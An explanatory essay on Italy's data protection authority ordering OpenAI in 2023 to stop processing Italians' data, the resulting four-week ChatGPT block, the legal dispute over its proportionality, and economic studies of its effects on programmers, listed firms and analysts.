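# The dispute over Italy's 2023 block of ChatGPT: was it proportionate?

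## The order against OpenAI and who switched ChatGPT off

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI, the American company that had released the chatbot ChatGPT four months earlier, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there the next day and restored it on 28 April. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate, while members of the authority defended it. Economists and judges have since added evidence that neither side had at the time. The dispute is about whether an authority that suspects a breach of privacy law may halt a new and popular service before it has finished investigating, and whether privacy law was the right instrument to use.

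### The Garante and its powers

The authority's full name is Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, and Italians call it the Garante or Garante Privacy. It is independent of the government and has a four-member board. In 2023 the members were Pasquale Stanzione (the president), Ginevra Cerrina Feroni, Agostino Ghiglia and Guido Scorza.

The main job of Italy's data protection authority is to enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018. Under the GDPR, personal data means any information that can be connected with an identifiable person, and processing means practically any operation on that data, from collecting to deleting it. A company that processes personal data needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. It must also tell people what it does with their data and keep the data accurate. Children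 get extra protection. These rules also apply to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it.

Under the EU's one-stop-shop rule, a company answers mainly to the data protection authority of the EU country where it has its main base. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order. But the Irish authority did not recognise it as OpenAI's European base until February 2024, according to the Tribunale di Roma (2026) judgment that found the Garante's later fine unlawful. The Garante could therefore act alone in March 2023.

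Article 58(2) of the GDPR lists the measures an authority may take. It may warn a company that planned processing is likely to break the law, or reprimand it for processing that already has. Under letter (d), it may order the company to bring its processing into line, in a set manner and by a set date. Under letter (f), it may go further and impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". It may also impose a fine, alongside or instead of these measures. The article does not require an authority to start with the mildest measure, but the GDPR's preamble does require each measure to be appropriate, necessary and proportionate.

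Proportionality is a legal test made up of three questions:

1. Is the measure suitable for its aim?
2. Is it necessary, in the sense that no milder measure would achieve the aim as well?
3. Is what it achieves worth what it costs?

A measure has to pass all three. Here, the question of necessity is whether an order under letter (d) would have been enough. That question is fairly concrete because the law lists the milder measures alongside the harsher ones.

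### The order of 30 March

The case began with a leak on 20 March 2023, when a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paid ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, these details included names, email and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI believed that the number of people whose data a stranger had actually seen was "extremely low". Press reports of the bug led the Italian data protection authority to open an inquiry on its own initiative, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision that imposed the fine.

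Yet the leak does not appear in the order. The order is about two pages long and stands on the authority's website as document 9870832. In it Garante Privacy (2023) mentioned only "numerous media reports on the operation of the ChatGPT service" and then listed four failings, none of which concerns security. Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing operations* (2023), a law firm's commentary, matched each to an article of the GDPR:

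- OpenAI gave no information about its processing, either to users or to the other people whose data it had collected (Article 13).
- It had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data and training its algorithms on them (Article 6).
- ChatGPT's answers did not always correspond to the facts, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data about people (Article 5).
- It did not check users' ages, although its terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 and over, and children could therefore receive answers unsuited to their development (Article 8).

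The order's wording on information is too strong, because OpenAI did have a privacy notice. The jurist Vitalba Azzollini, who defended the order in a newspaper article of 5 April, answered this objection by arguing that the notice lacked essential elements. She granted that OpenAI was commonly known to use the data to develop and improve the system, but said the company had neither spelled out nor ruled out other purposes. That is a defect under the GDPR, though a smaller one than giving no notice at all.

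The missing age check mattered more than its place at the end of the list suggests. Stanzione cited it, together with "all the infringements detected", as the reason for extending the limitation to all the personal data of people in Italy, and Clifford Chance reported that the authority gave it a pivotal role in the decision to act. An order that covered only training on Italian users' conversations, for example, would not have changed children's access.

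Stanzione signed the order alone. The Garante's internal rules allow this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the board, but such a measure is treated as never having had effect unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, within thirty days. The order cites the rule but gives no reason why the board could not have met. The order was also expressly provisional, since the investigation opened at the same time. Clifford Chance described the authority's usual approach in such cases as "stop the processing first – investigate later", and thought it had proved effective in getting companies to talk.

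The limitation took effect on the day OpenAI received the order. OpenAI then had 20 days to report how it had carried out the order and to offer anything that might justify the violations. The 20 days applied only to this report, but many readers took them for a grace period. Meyer (2023), in *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe’s privacy*, wrote that OpenAI had 20 days to comply with the ban. A company that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, and Stanzione added a reminder of the criminal penalties in Italian law. OpenAI could challenge the order in court within 60 days.

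### From 31 March to 28 April

The Garante announced the order on Friday 31 March, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy that evening. It paused renewals and refunded everyone in Italy who had bought a Plus subscription in March.

OpenAI wrote on 3 April that it was willing to meet. On 4 April the Garante sent it questions about how ChatGPT worked, what OpenAI told people about their data, how it kept out children under 13, and the leak. The Garante's board and OpenAI's executives held a videoconference on 5 April. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attended, and the company promised to be more open about its handling of user data and to do more to verify ages, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. In letters of 6 and 7 April OpenAI offered to cooperate and asked the Garante to revoke the order, according to the preamble to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023).

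On 8 April, the day before Easter, the board met in extraordinary session for a first look at OpenAI's proposals, according to AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023). At that meeting it ratified the order Stanzione had signed. Three days later it used a different power, letter (d), to order OpenAI to take nine measures. It agreed to suspend the limitation as soon as OpenAI had carried out seven of them, which were due by 30 April.

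OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had done so, and ChatGPT returned to Italy the same day. The company conceded little, saying that it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The Garante acknowledged "the steps forward made by OpenAI" and said that its inquiries would continue (The Decoder, 2023, *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review*).

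### Who blocked ChatGPT?

Altman announced on Twitter that OpenAI would "of course defer to the Italian government" and had ceased offering ChatGPT in Italy, "though we think we are following all privacy laws". Telangana Today's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT for users in Italy* (2023) printed the tweet and a letter in which OpenAI told its users that it had disabled the service "at the request of the Italian Garante". A spokesperson told Meyer that the company believed it complied with the GDPR and looked forward to working with the regulator and "educating them on how our systems are built and used". By OpenAI's account, Italy made the decision and the company complied under protest.

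The sociologist Antonio Casilli disputed nearly all of Altman's account in *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (2023). He wrote that Altman had named the wrong institution, since the Garante is independent and the government was not involved. He added that the Garante had ordered a provisional limitation of processing, not a closure. It had seized no servers and lacked the technical means to shut the service down, and OpenAI still had 20 days to respond. Casilli concluded that the withdrawal was a corporate decision, presumably made to win public sympathy and push the authority to reconsider.

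He compared it with an episode from 1984, when Silvio Berlusconi, then a television entrepreneur, was illegally broadcasting three national channels through small local stations. After judges in a few cities intervened, Berlusconi could have complied by broadcasting only locally, but he switched the channels off. Viewers protested in the streets, and the prime minister rushed through decrees that legalised his networks.

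Casilli is right about the institution, and OpenAI's letter to its users named the correct one. He is wrong about the 20 days, as Meyer is, because a company that went on processing Italian users' data on 1 April would have been in breach that day. This weakens the parallel with Berlusconi, who could fall back on a smaller, lawful version of his business. The disagreement depends on whether OpenAI had one too.

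In the article of 5 April, *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, Azzollini agreed with Casilli that the Garante had not formally imposed a block. She explained that limiting processing means singling out certain data and making them inaccessible, so OpenAI could in principle have kept offering ChatGPT without using the data of people in Italy. It had not done so, and she suspected that this was less a choice than an admission that the system did not allow anyone to isolate particular people's data. She did not think this excused OpenAI. The GDPR gives every individual the right to have their data corrected or erased, and a company that cannot find Italians' data for an authority presumably cannot do so for an individual who asks.

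Azzollini conflates two very different kinds of data. The first is users' account details, internet addresses and whatever they type into ChatGPT. OpenAI could isolate this data fairly easily, as it showed when it identified and refunded its Italian subscribers. But a chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI could not exclude the data of users in Italy without ceasing to serve them. The second is data about people in Italy, whether or not they use ChatGPT, in the text on which OpenAI trained the model. Azzollini's suspicion looks sound for this data. Clifford Chance noted that in late April OpenAI still described correcting inaccurate information as technically impossible for the time being and offered erasure instead.

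Blocking access from Italy did nothing about that second body of data. A user in Paris could still ask ChatGPT about a private citizen of Bologna. Meyer wrote on the first day that it was not entirely clear whether the Garante also wanted ChatGPT to stop returning information about Italians. If the order is read literally, as covering all the personal data of people in Italy, OpenAI's response fell short, and full compliance might have required taking the model offline everywhere. The Garante never pursued the issue. The block was also narrow in that OpenAI's programming interface and Microsoft's Bing kept working in Italy, as a user remarked in *ChatGPT disabled for users in Italy*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

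The text of the order supports Casilli and Azzollini on the wording and OpenAI on the effect. Stanzione imposed a "provisional limitation of the processing of personal data". He did not order the company to close ChatGPT or bar visitors from Italy, and Clifford Chance reported the authority's clarification that ChatGPT as such could go on operating. But the limitation took effect immediately and covered all processing of the personal data of everyone in Italy. Azzollini's milder sense of "limitation" comes from a passage in the GDPR's preamble about freezing selected data, whereas Stanzione relied on Article 58(2)(f), under which a limitation can go as far as a ban. The Italian version of the law uses *limitazione* in both places, while the English version uses "restriction" in the preamble and "limitation" in the article.

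The Garante's public statements support the same conclusion. VareseNews' *Raccolta illecita di dati personali, il Garante della privacy blocca ChatGPT* (2023) reproduced the authority's press release of 31 March, which opened with the words "Stop a ChatGPT". The headline of an English translation, Garante Privacy's *Artificial intelligence*, also described the authority as blocking the chatbot. On 12 April, in the English half of Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority announced that once it suspended the limitation, ChatGPT would "be available once again from Italy". It would have had no reason to say this if it had thought the service was down only because OpenAI had chosen to switch it off.

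Casilli offered no evidence of OpenAI's motive beyond the tweet and the precedent. OpenAI may well have welcomed the sympathy. But over the following week it offered to meet by the third day and submitted written proposals by the seventh, which looks more like an attempt to restore its service than to bring down a regulator.

OpenAI switched ChatGPT off itself, but the order left it no lawful way to keep serving people in Italy with the product it had. Because the loss of access was a foreseeable result of the order, the Garante has to justify that loss, as well as the limit on data processing, to show that the order was proportionate. If OpenAI had withdrawn freely, the Garante would have to justify only the limit on data processing, and whatever Italians lost in those four weeks would be OpenAI's responsibility.

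## Was the block disproportionate and hypocritical?

On Sunday 2 April, three days after Stanzione signed the order, Salvini criticised it on Instagram. He was deputy prime minister, transport minister and leader of the League, a party in the governing coalition. *Italian minister says country’s ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (Maccioni and Pollina, 2023) reports that he called the decision "disproportionate" and "hypocritical" because "privacy issues concern practically all online services". He warned of harm to Italian business and innovation. He wrote that regulators and legislators should control new technology through international cooperation, "but it cannot be blocked".

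On Tuesday he repeated the argument to the Foreign Press Association in Rome. According to Futurism, he called ChatGPT "a work tool" on which plenty of young Italians, firms and start-ups had come to rely, and said Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe without it. He said only one of the 27 EU countries had acted, so either the other 26 were "distracted, tolerant and uninterested, or there has clearly been too much zeal".

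Disproportion and hypocrisy are different faults. An authority can be too harsh even if it treats every company alike, and it can single out one company for a measure that the company deserves.

### The critics' case

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford and Bologna, made a more careful case than Salvini in an interview republished by the trade association BIIA. He accepted much of the Garante's criticism, saying that ChatGPT had no real age filter and that its data management was "certainly not up to European standards", although he thought OpenAI did inform users clearly. But he called the block "a draconian reaction" and said the solution "should be a compromise, not a blockade". He thought OpenAI could have introduced stricter registration and tighter data rules while the service kept running.

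Floridi also expected the block to work badly. Anyone with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's country, could keep using ChatGPT, while people who had never heard of VPNs lost access and schools could no longer lawfully teach pupils to use the tool well. He was right that the block was easy to evade. On the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, Alessandro (2023) described a friend with no technical background who said she would not give up ChatGPT, installed a VPN and was using the tool again the same evening.

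Italian entrepreneurs objected too. Terzogiornale, which sided with the Garante, wrote scornfully of a chorus of critics, led by the newspaper *la Repubblica*, that included start-up founders and scholars of digital ethics. Its account still shows that the criticism reached well beyond the League.

Oreste Pollicino and Giovanni De Gregorio made the most precise legal objection in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*. Pollicino teaches constitutional law at Bocconi University in Milan, and De Gregorio teaches law and technology in Lisbon. They pointed out that the order did not mention how the Garante had weighed other interests, such as users' freedom to access ChatGPT. This is a serious omission, because nobody can judge whether a measure is proportionate without considering the interests it harms.

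### The Garante's defence

Scorza did most of the explaining to the press. Clifford Chance summarised his three main reasons for the block, which all came from the order: OpenAI had trained its algorithm on the data of billions of people without telling them or having a proper legal basis, it had not properly informed its users, and ChatGPT's answers could be inaccurate. He proposed that the Garante and OpenAI work out remedies together, starting with the videoconference of 5 April.

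Scorza's list leaves out the lack of an age check, which was central to the decision. Perhaps he thought the other grounds would interest journalists more. But the difference between his list and the decision affects the defence of the block, because some of these failings could more easily wait a few weeks for a remedy than others.

The authority insisted throughout that it was not hostile to the technology. On 6 April it said that it had no intention of putting a brake on AI but that companies had to respect the rules protecting Italians' and Europeans' personal data, according to Finyear's *ChatGPT maker to propose remedies over Italian ban*. Floridi's interviewer cited a similar statement, carried by HuffPost and attributed to the authority, that it had nothing against progress but that innovation could not come at the expense of people's rights. Scorza also denied any conflict between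 technology and rules at an event about technology in schools, where he said that people should be free to choose whether to join "this collective experiment", FBK Magazine reported.

Stanzione's defence was gloomier and gave more weight to children. In his annual report of July 2023, he warned that AI and the metaverse could produce alienating and self-destructive situations (Razzante, 2023, *Intelligenza artificiale*). A year later, he told parliament that the special protection of minors' data had played a decisive part in controlling access by children under 14 to chatbots such as Replika and ChatGPT, whose content was often unsuitable, for instance because it was sexually explicit (Stanzione, 2024, *Regolare il futuro*). He rejected both blind faith in technical solutions and "neo-Luddism".

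Some people who lost the service sided with the Garante. The journalist Marco Giovannelli used ChatGPT on the morning of 31 March to devise a test on young people's language, and he was not happy when it disappeared that evening. But in *ChatGPT e privacy*, Giovannelli (2023) described the Garante as David defending Italians against Goliath.

Speaking in a personal capacity at a conference in 2024, Scorza acknowledged that stopping OpenAI's processing had been unpopular with consumers, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Scorza*. He added that the Garante would try to act as fast as possible on AI and that this sometimes meant making mistakes, but he did not say that the ChatGPT order was one of them.

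Rome's public prosecutors are investigating all four members of the 2023 board for alleged embezzlement and corruption, after a series of television reports. Scorza resigned in January 2026, denying any responsibility but saying the Garante needed credibility, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Privacy Guarantor*. Zazoom's *Garante della privacy si apre il caso sulla proposta di aumento* (2026) shows that Stanzione was still president and the investigation still open in November 2026. The case centres on fines against Meta and the airline ITA Airways, not on ChatGPT. One of the prosecutors' hypotheses is that board members kept penalties light because of personal relationships with companies. If the prosecutors proved this, the Garante's reputation for even-handedness would suffer badly, but the merits of the 2023 order would be unchanged.

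### Did the Garante single out ChatGPT?

Salvini was probably right that practically all online services have privacy problems. This does not excuse OpenAI, since a company may not break the law just because others do. To show hypocrisy, he would have needed evidence that the Garante had spared comparable services.

The Garante's record suggests that it did not single out ChatGPT. Pollina and Mukherjee report in *Exclusive-Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban* that it was the first authority in Europe to ban the AI chatbot Replika, to fine the facial recognition company Clearview AI and to restrict TikTok. Replika is the closest comparison, since it was a similar product that faced a similar measure, though it was far less famous than ChatGPT. In February 2023, less than two months before the ChatGPT order, the Garante barred Replika's maker from using Italian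 users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people, the Taipei Times reported.

ChatGPT was also hard to equate with other online services. A search engine lists sources that the user can weigh, whereas a chatbot gives a finished answer and may invent facts about a real person. Floridi weakened his own side's case when he reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had wrongly described him as a Belgian philosopher. However, OpenAI had a better answer than most companies to the most familiar complaint about online services. In a post of 6 April, it said that it did not use data for advertising or for building profiles of people.

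Floridi's version of the charge is harder to answer. He argued that, to be consistent, the Garante would also have to block similar applications from Google, Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's Bing, which used OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, so Italians could still use much the same model, with a similar risk of errors about people.

The one-stop-shop rule explains part of this. Microsoft, Google and Meta, unlike OpenAI at the time, had recognised European bases in Ireland and answered mainly to the Irish authority. Another authority could still have acted against Bing under Article 66 of the GDPR, which allows provisional measures on an authority's own territory for up to three months, but it would have had to show an urgent need.

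The rest of the explanation is less flattering and lies in how the board usually found its cases. In May 2023 board member Agostino Ghiglia told Pollina and Mukherjee that "we simply explore digital tools and applications once they are available". Members had explored ChatGPT and realised that it did not comply. The authority had 144 staff, most of them with a background in law, and was still looking for three AI advisers. A small office that tries out whatever is new will naturally reach the most talked-about product first. The broad review of online AI applications that Ghiglia announced that month might have corrected this, but it came after the block, and a regulator worried about consistency would have preferred to begin with it.

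The Garante has acted against other companies since then. It fined the chatbot company Character.AI in 2026 for failings in data protection, according to Radio Radicale's *Intelligenza artificiale, privacy e consapevolezza* (2026), and later that year it announced, in Garante Privacy's *Facebook*, an €805 million fine against Meta. These cases came too late to reveal much about the board's thinking in 2023. On the other side, when Stanzione listed the AI systems on which the Garante had intervened over the previous year, he named ChatGPT, Replika and Sora, two of which are OpenAI products. Still, the evidence suggests that the Garante chose its targets unsystematically, which is a weaker charge than hypocrisy.

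### One country in 27

Salvini's figure was correct. No other EU authority stopped ChatGPT, either in April or later. But his explanation, that the others were indifferent or Italy was overzealous, left out the possibility that they had not yet made up their minds. Reuters' *Italy's ChatGPT ban attracts EU privacy regulators* (2023) found a range of positions on 3 April, the day between his two statements:

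- The French and Irish authorities had contacted the Garante to learn the basis of the order, and Ireland's promised to coordinate with all its EU counterparts.
- Germany's data protection commissioner told a newspaper that Germany could follow Italy and block ChatGPT.
- Spain's authority had received no complaint but did not rule out an investigation.
- Sweden's had no plan for a ban and was not in touch with the Garante.

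Only the Swedish response really fits Salvini's description. But the German government agreed with him, and a spokesman said a ban would not be necessary. The disagreement was therefore partly between governments and the independent authorities that enforce privacy law, in Germany as well as in Italy.

One reply to Salvini was that Italy was ahead of its neighbours. Univr Magazine argued that Italy empowers an independent authority to suspend activities that break European rules, and compared this with the country's early response to Covid. This gets the law wrong, because Article 58 of the GDPR gives the same power to the authorities of every member state, all of which are supposed to be independent. The other 26 countries could therefore have done the same as Italy, but chose not to.

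On 13 April the EU's data protection authorities set up a task force on ChatGPT to cooperate and exchange information about enforcement, according to a notice from Garante Privacy. The European Data Protection Board, where these authorities sit together, had first discussed the Garante's position, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Within two weeks, the order had helped to produce some of the international cooperation between regulators that Salvini, who opposed the order, had asked for. Pollicino and De Gregorio would have preferred coordination before the order, and warned that the European model would fragment if each national authority acted separately.

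When ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI extended several of its changes to the whole of Europe, including a right for anyone, user or not, to opt out of having their data used for training. People in the other 26 EU countries, such as Spain and Germany, gained this right without losing access to the service. A critic can conclude that those countries did not need a block, and doubt that Italy did. A defender can answer that they benefited from pressure that only Italy was willing to apply. Which view is right depends on whether OpenAI would have made the changes without a block.

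### Would a deadline have been enough?

The obvious alternative was an order under letter (d), which would have set a deadline for changes while ChatGPT stayed online. Pollicino and De Gregorio thought an even milder step, a preliminary exchange with the company, could have avoided a ban. They also thought the other board members should have been involved earlier.

Defenders of the order argued that an authority that sees people's rights being violated has to protect them first, and can then discuss remedies with the company. They also argued that acting first had worked. OpenAI did not respond over the first weekend, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters, but within days it was in talks with the Garante's board. Clifford Chance thought the approach could even be considered open, since the Garante was seeking a dialogue instead of simply imposing a penalty.

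The practical answer proves less than it seems to, because the Garante had not tried a milder approach and so OpenAI had never refused one. OpenAI had just set up an Irish subsidiary and was presumably expecting to deal with European regulators anyway. A deadline would also have carried the threat of a heavy fine. OpenAI would probably have acted more slowly under that threat alone, but there is no evidence that it would have refused to act.

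The principled answer depends on what the block actually protected people from, and this varies with the ground:

- **Information.** OpenAI could write a better privacy notice in days. Users would have lost little if ChatGPT had stayed up in the meantime.
- **Training on data from the web.** Shutting out Italian users put pressure on the company but removed nobody's data from the model.
- **Training on conversations.** Here the block did prevent further harm, since OpenAI said on 6 April that ChatGPT improved through training on people's conversations with it. But the Garante could have prohibited that use alone.
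- **Accuracy.** OpenAI still could not correct false information when the Garante let the service return.
- **Children.** Every day that ChatGPT stayed up without an age check, children could use it. No narrower limit on data processing would have kept them out.

The case for an immediate stop therefore rests mainly on protecting children, as Stanzione's account suggests, though Scorza's does not. The argument has some force, but it has two weaknesses. First, ChatGPT had been open to children for four months, and the order does not explain why stopping it had become urgent by 30 March. Antonio (2023), another contributor to the Nexa list, made this objection within days and guessed that the real reason was the leak of 20 March. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome, had told the same list that he found the decision formally unimpeachable. Both could be right, since an order can be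 formally valid and poorly reasoned. The second weakness is the remedy that the Garante accepted on 28 April. OpenAI asked users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent, and the Garante left effective age verification for later. A child could get past this question by lying. If the question was enough protection to reopen the service, a short deadline for adding it might have been enough at the start.

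The two answers are also in tension. The person who spoke to Reuters said the order was meant to start a dialogue, not to ban the tool. If dialogue was the aim, the necessity test is very hard to pass, because a letter or a summons is a milder way to start one. If the aim was to protect children, OpenAI's quick entry into talks is a welcome side effect and does not justify the order.

The later part of the block is harder to defend than the beginning. On 30 March the Garante was dealing with an unfamiliar company that might have ignored it. By 11 April it had found OpenAI willing enough to justify reassessing the limitation, according to its decision setting out the required measures. It then had the cooperative company and list of changes with a deadline that a milder approach would have aimed for. It could have lifted the limitation that day and restored it if OpenAI missed the deadline,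 or at least lifted it as soon as the age question was in place. Instead it made all seven measures a condition, and the block lasted another 17 days.

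## What the four weeks without ChatGPT cost

When Salvini and Italian entrepreneurs warned that the block would harm business and innovation, nobody had figures to test the claim. Economists soon had an unusually good chance to measure the effects, because the block came without warning, affected one country and ended after four weeks. Most of them used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. If Italian programmers' output fell by 10% while French programmers' output fell by 4%, economists would attribute the six-point difference to the block, assuming that both groups' output would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

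### The 50% fall

The first estimate appeared on 20 April, while ChatGPT was still unavailable. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. The two economists concluded that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the block and then recovered.

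The 50% drop in output refers only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can download and install, and only to users who named a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The sample contained roughly 960 such users in Italy, so the drop amounts to about a dozen fewer people publishing a release on each of two days. Three broader measures of these users' activity showed no statistically significant change, and neither did any measure for users who named no organisation.

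A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covered 36,358 GitHub users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared four working days on either side of the block. They now counted a user as productive on any day the user did at least one of several things, such as saving a change to some code, closing a bug report or publishing a release. They also divided users by experience instead of by organisation, with accounts opened in 2017 as the dividing line.

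On this broader measure, the block had no significant effect on output overall or on experienced users' output, except that Italians closed fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests attached to a project. Without ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, though the effect then shrank. Projects also accepted more of the changes they proposed.

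The 50% figure seems to have disappeared mainly because releases were no longer the main measure. The broader measures had not shown a significant fall in 2023 either, so the data in the two papers conflict less than the abstracts do. The authors' interpretation changed more. In 2023 they thought developers had lost time looking for ways round the block. In 2024 they suggested ChatGPT had been giving novices code with errors they could not recognise, though they conceded it might simply have distracted them.

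The novices' improvement is a little doubtful. As a check, Kreitmeir and Raschky ran the same test on the week before the block, which should have shown no effect. Instead, the measure of accepted changes had fallen slightly for less experienced Italians relative to their European peers. Some of the later rise may therefore be a return to normal after a poor week.

### Sixteen weeks instead of eight days

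Four days is a short time in which to measure the effect of losing a software tool. A developer may finish that week's work anyway and fall behind on the next task, or may lose a morning installing a VPN and then carry on as before. A longer window captures both the delayed losses and the recovery, but it also gives other differences between countries, such as holidays, more time to affect the results.

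In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. They counted the projects each user started, the changes each saved and the changes each proposed to other people's projects. By this measure, productivity in Italy was 6.4% lower during the block and returned to its earlier level when ChatGPT came back. The average Italian user made about six such contributions a week, so the loss was about 0.4 of a contribution a week.

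Users in Italy also took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the block, although the statistical evidence is weaker. Their reviews and discussions of other people's code did not change significantly during the block, but rose to 9.6% above the pre-block level once ChatGPT came back. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for such work. But these users also had ChatGPT before the block, so this does not easily explain why the activity rose above its earlier level.

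The sharpest conflict with the 2024 paper is over novices. Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest quarter of users produced 15.2% less during the block and had not fully recovered four weeks after it, while more experienced users' productivity did not change significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices gained during the block.

The length of the window, which Bonabi and colleagues point to, cannot fully explain the difference between the studies. In their own results, the overall fall was 8.7% in the first week of the block, larger than over the full month. It was still about 8% when they compared that week with the week immediately before it, which is nearly the comparison Kreitmeir and Raschky made. The studies also differ in their comparison countries and in who counts as a novice. Bonabi and colleagues counted contributions, which gives prolific users more weight,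 whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user had been active at all. But novices still did better when Kreitmeir and Raschky used counts. Nobody has reconciled the two results, so even the direction of the effect on novices is uncertain.

The 2025 study is the better guide to the overall effect, since it covers the whole block and checks that the countries had followed similar trends for the two months before it. Its weekly estimates are also relevant to the 17 days after 11 April, the hardest part of the block to defend. Productivity was clearly lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and lower again in the fourth, though the last fall is only weakly significant. The fourth week included Liberation Day, an Italian holiday that fell on a Tuesday. The study adjusts for public holidays, but presumably not for Italians who also took the Monday off.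 The block may therefore have reduced developers' productivity rather little in the later weeks.

All three papers cover only public projects, many of them run by volunteers, so they provide little evidence about companies' private code. Developers also had substitutes, including GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which was unaffected. Italians could still use Microsoft's Bing, which Bonabi and colleagues overlook when they write that no other general-purpose chatbot was available in the three countries at the time.

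### A 9% loss on the stock market?

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compares the share prices of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms of similar size, profitability and industry elsewhere in Europe. It classes firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services as highly exposed to generative AI, because ChatGPT can help with many of their workers' tasks. Shares in one such firm, the Milan-listed Expert.AI, which had launched a product incorporating GPT in February 2023, fell by about 8% on the day the Garante announced the order.

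Over the whole block, a portfolio of exposed Italian firms did about 5.5% worse than a portfolio of less exposed ones. Elsewhere in Europe, exposed firms did better than less exposed ones. Adjusting for this raises the Italian shortfall to 8.7%, given as "around 9%" in the paper's abstract.

This is a gap between two groups of firms, and it can open without any loss to the market as a whole. Suppose that exposed firms are worth €10 billion and all the others €90 billion. If the exposed firms lose 8.1% and the others gain 0.9%, the gap is nine points, but each change amounts to €810 million, so the market's total value is unchanged. If the exposed firms had lost 9% and the others had stayed level, the gap would also be nine points, but the market would have fallen by 0.9%.

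Bertomeu and colleagues found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole. They suggest that the block may have helped large established firms by depriving their smaller rivals of a cheap tool. The finding rules out reading the 9% as damage to the economy, though there may still have been a small total loss, which would be hard to detect among normal fluctuations in share prices. WashU Olin's press office presented the 9% as economic damage when it wrote in the headline of *A cautionary tale* (2023) that the ban had hurt "businesses, economy".

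The paper also reports that newer and smaller firms did about 7% worse than older and larger ones. This gives only limited support to Salvini's concern about start-ups, because the sample consists of listed firms and most start-ups have no share price. "Small" here means below the median for listed firms in the same industry, and the typical firm in the sample was worth about €315 million.

It is also unclear what investors were reacting to. A month without a chatbot can hardly remove 9% of the value of a company that expects to earn profits for decades. If lost access alone explained the drop, prices should have recovered once ChatGPT returned, but the authors found no notable recovery in the following two months. They suspect that investors had become less confident about how Italy would regulate AI. That would be a real cost of the order, and one that would outlast the four weeks of lost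 access. Something unrelated may instead have depressed these firms' share prices. The authors tested one such explanation, that exposed firms are generally more sensitive to bad news about Italy. They looked at the days after Moody's lowered its outlook for the country's debt in August 2022 and found that exposed firms did not fall behind.

The abstract of the journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on financial analysts and does not mention the 9%. This omission is not a retraction, but the figure is no longer presented as a main finding and is best treated as preliminary.

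The result about analysts is more convincing. The 2023 version compares analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, so news about a company could not explain a difference between the two groups. The likelihood that an analyst in Italy would issue any forecast in a given month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group. According to the 2025 abstract, forecasts also became less accurate, and software that detects AI-written text indicated that analysts in Italy were using AI less. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, a sign that they were less sure what the shares were worth. This is real harm to business, though much smaller than a 9% fall in share prices suggests.

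### How many people got round the block?

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at evasion of the block in both their papers. On its first working day, Italian searches about VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's index of search interest than the pattern in other EU countries would predict. These points are not percentages of all searches. The excess faded over the next three days, as one would expect if people had found what they were looking for. The use of bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, rose by about 9% over the week, while ordinary use of Tor hardly changed. They had no daily data on VPN use, so the number of people who got round the block is unknown.

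The block was probably easier to evade at home than at work, because many companies forbid VPNs on their networks. The fall in analysts' use of AI is consistent with this.

Researchers tend to think evasion makes their estimates too low, since some of the people they count as cut off still had ChatGPT. The estimates do understate how much ChatGPT helps a programmer, but they don't need to be raised to judge proportionality, which depends on the harm the block did in practice. Evasion reduced that harm, but it also reduced the protection, since a teenager with a VPN could still use a chatbot that did not check ages.

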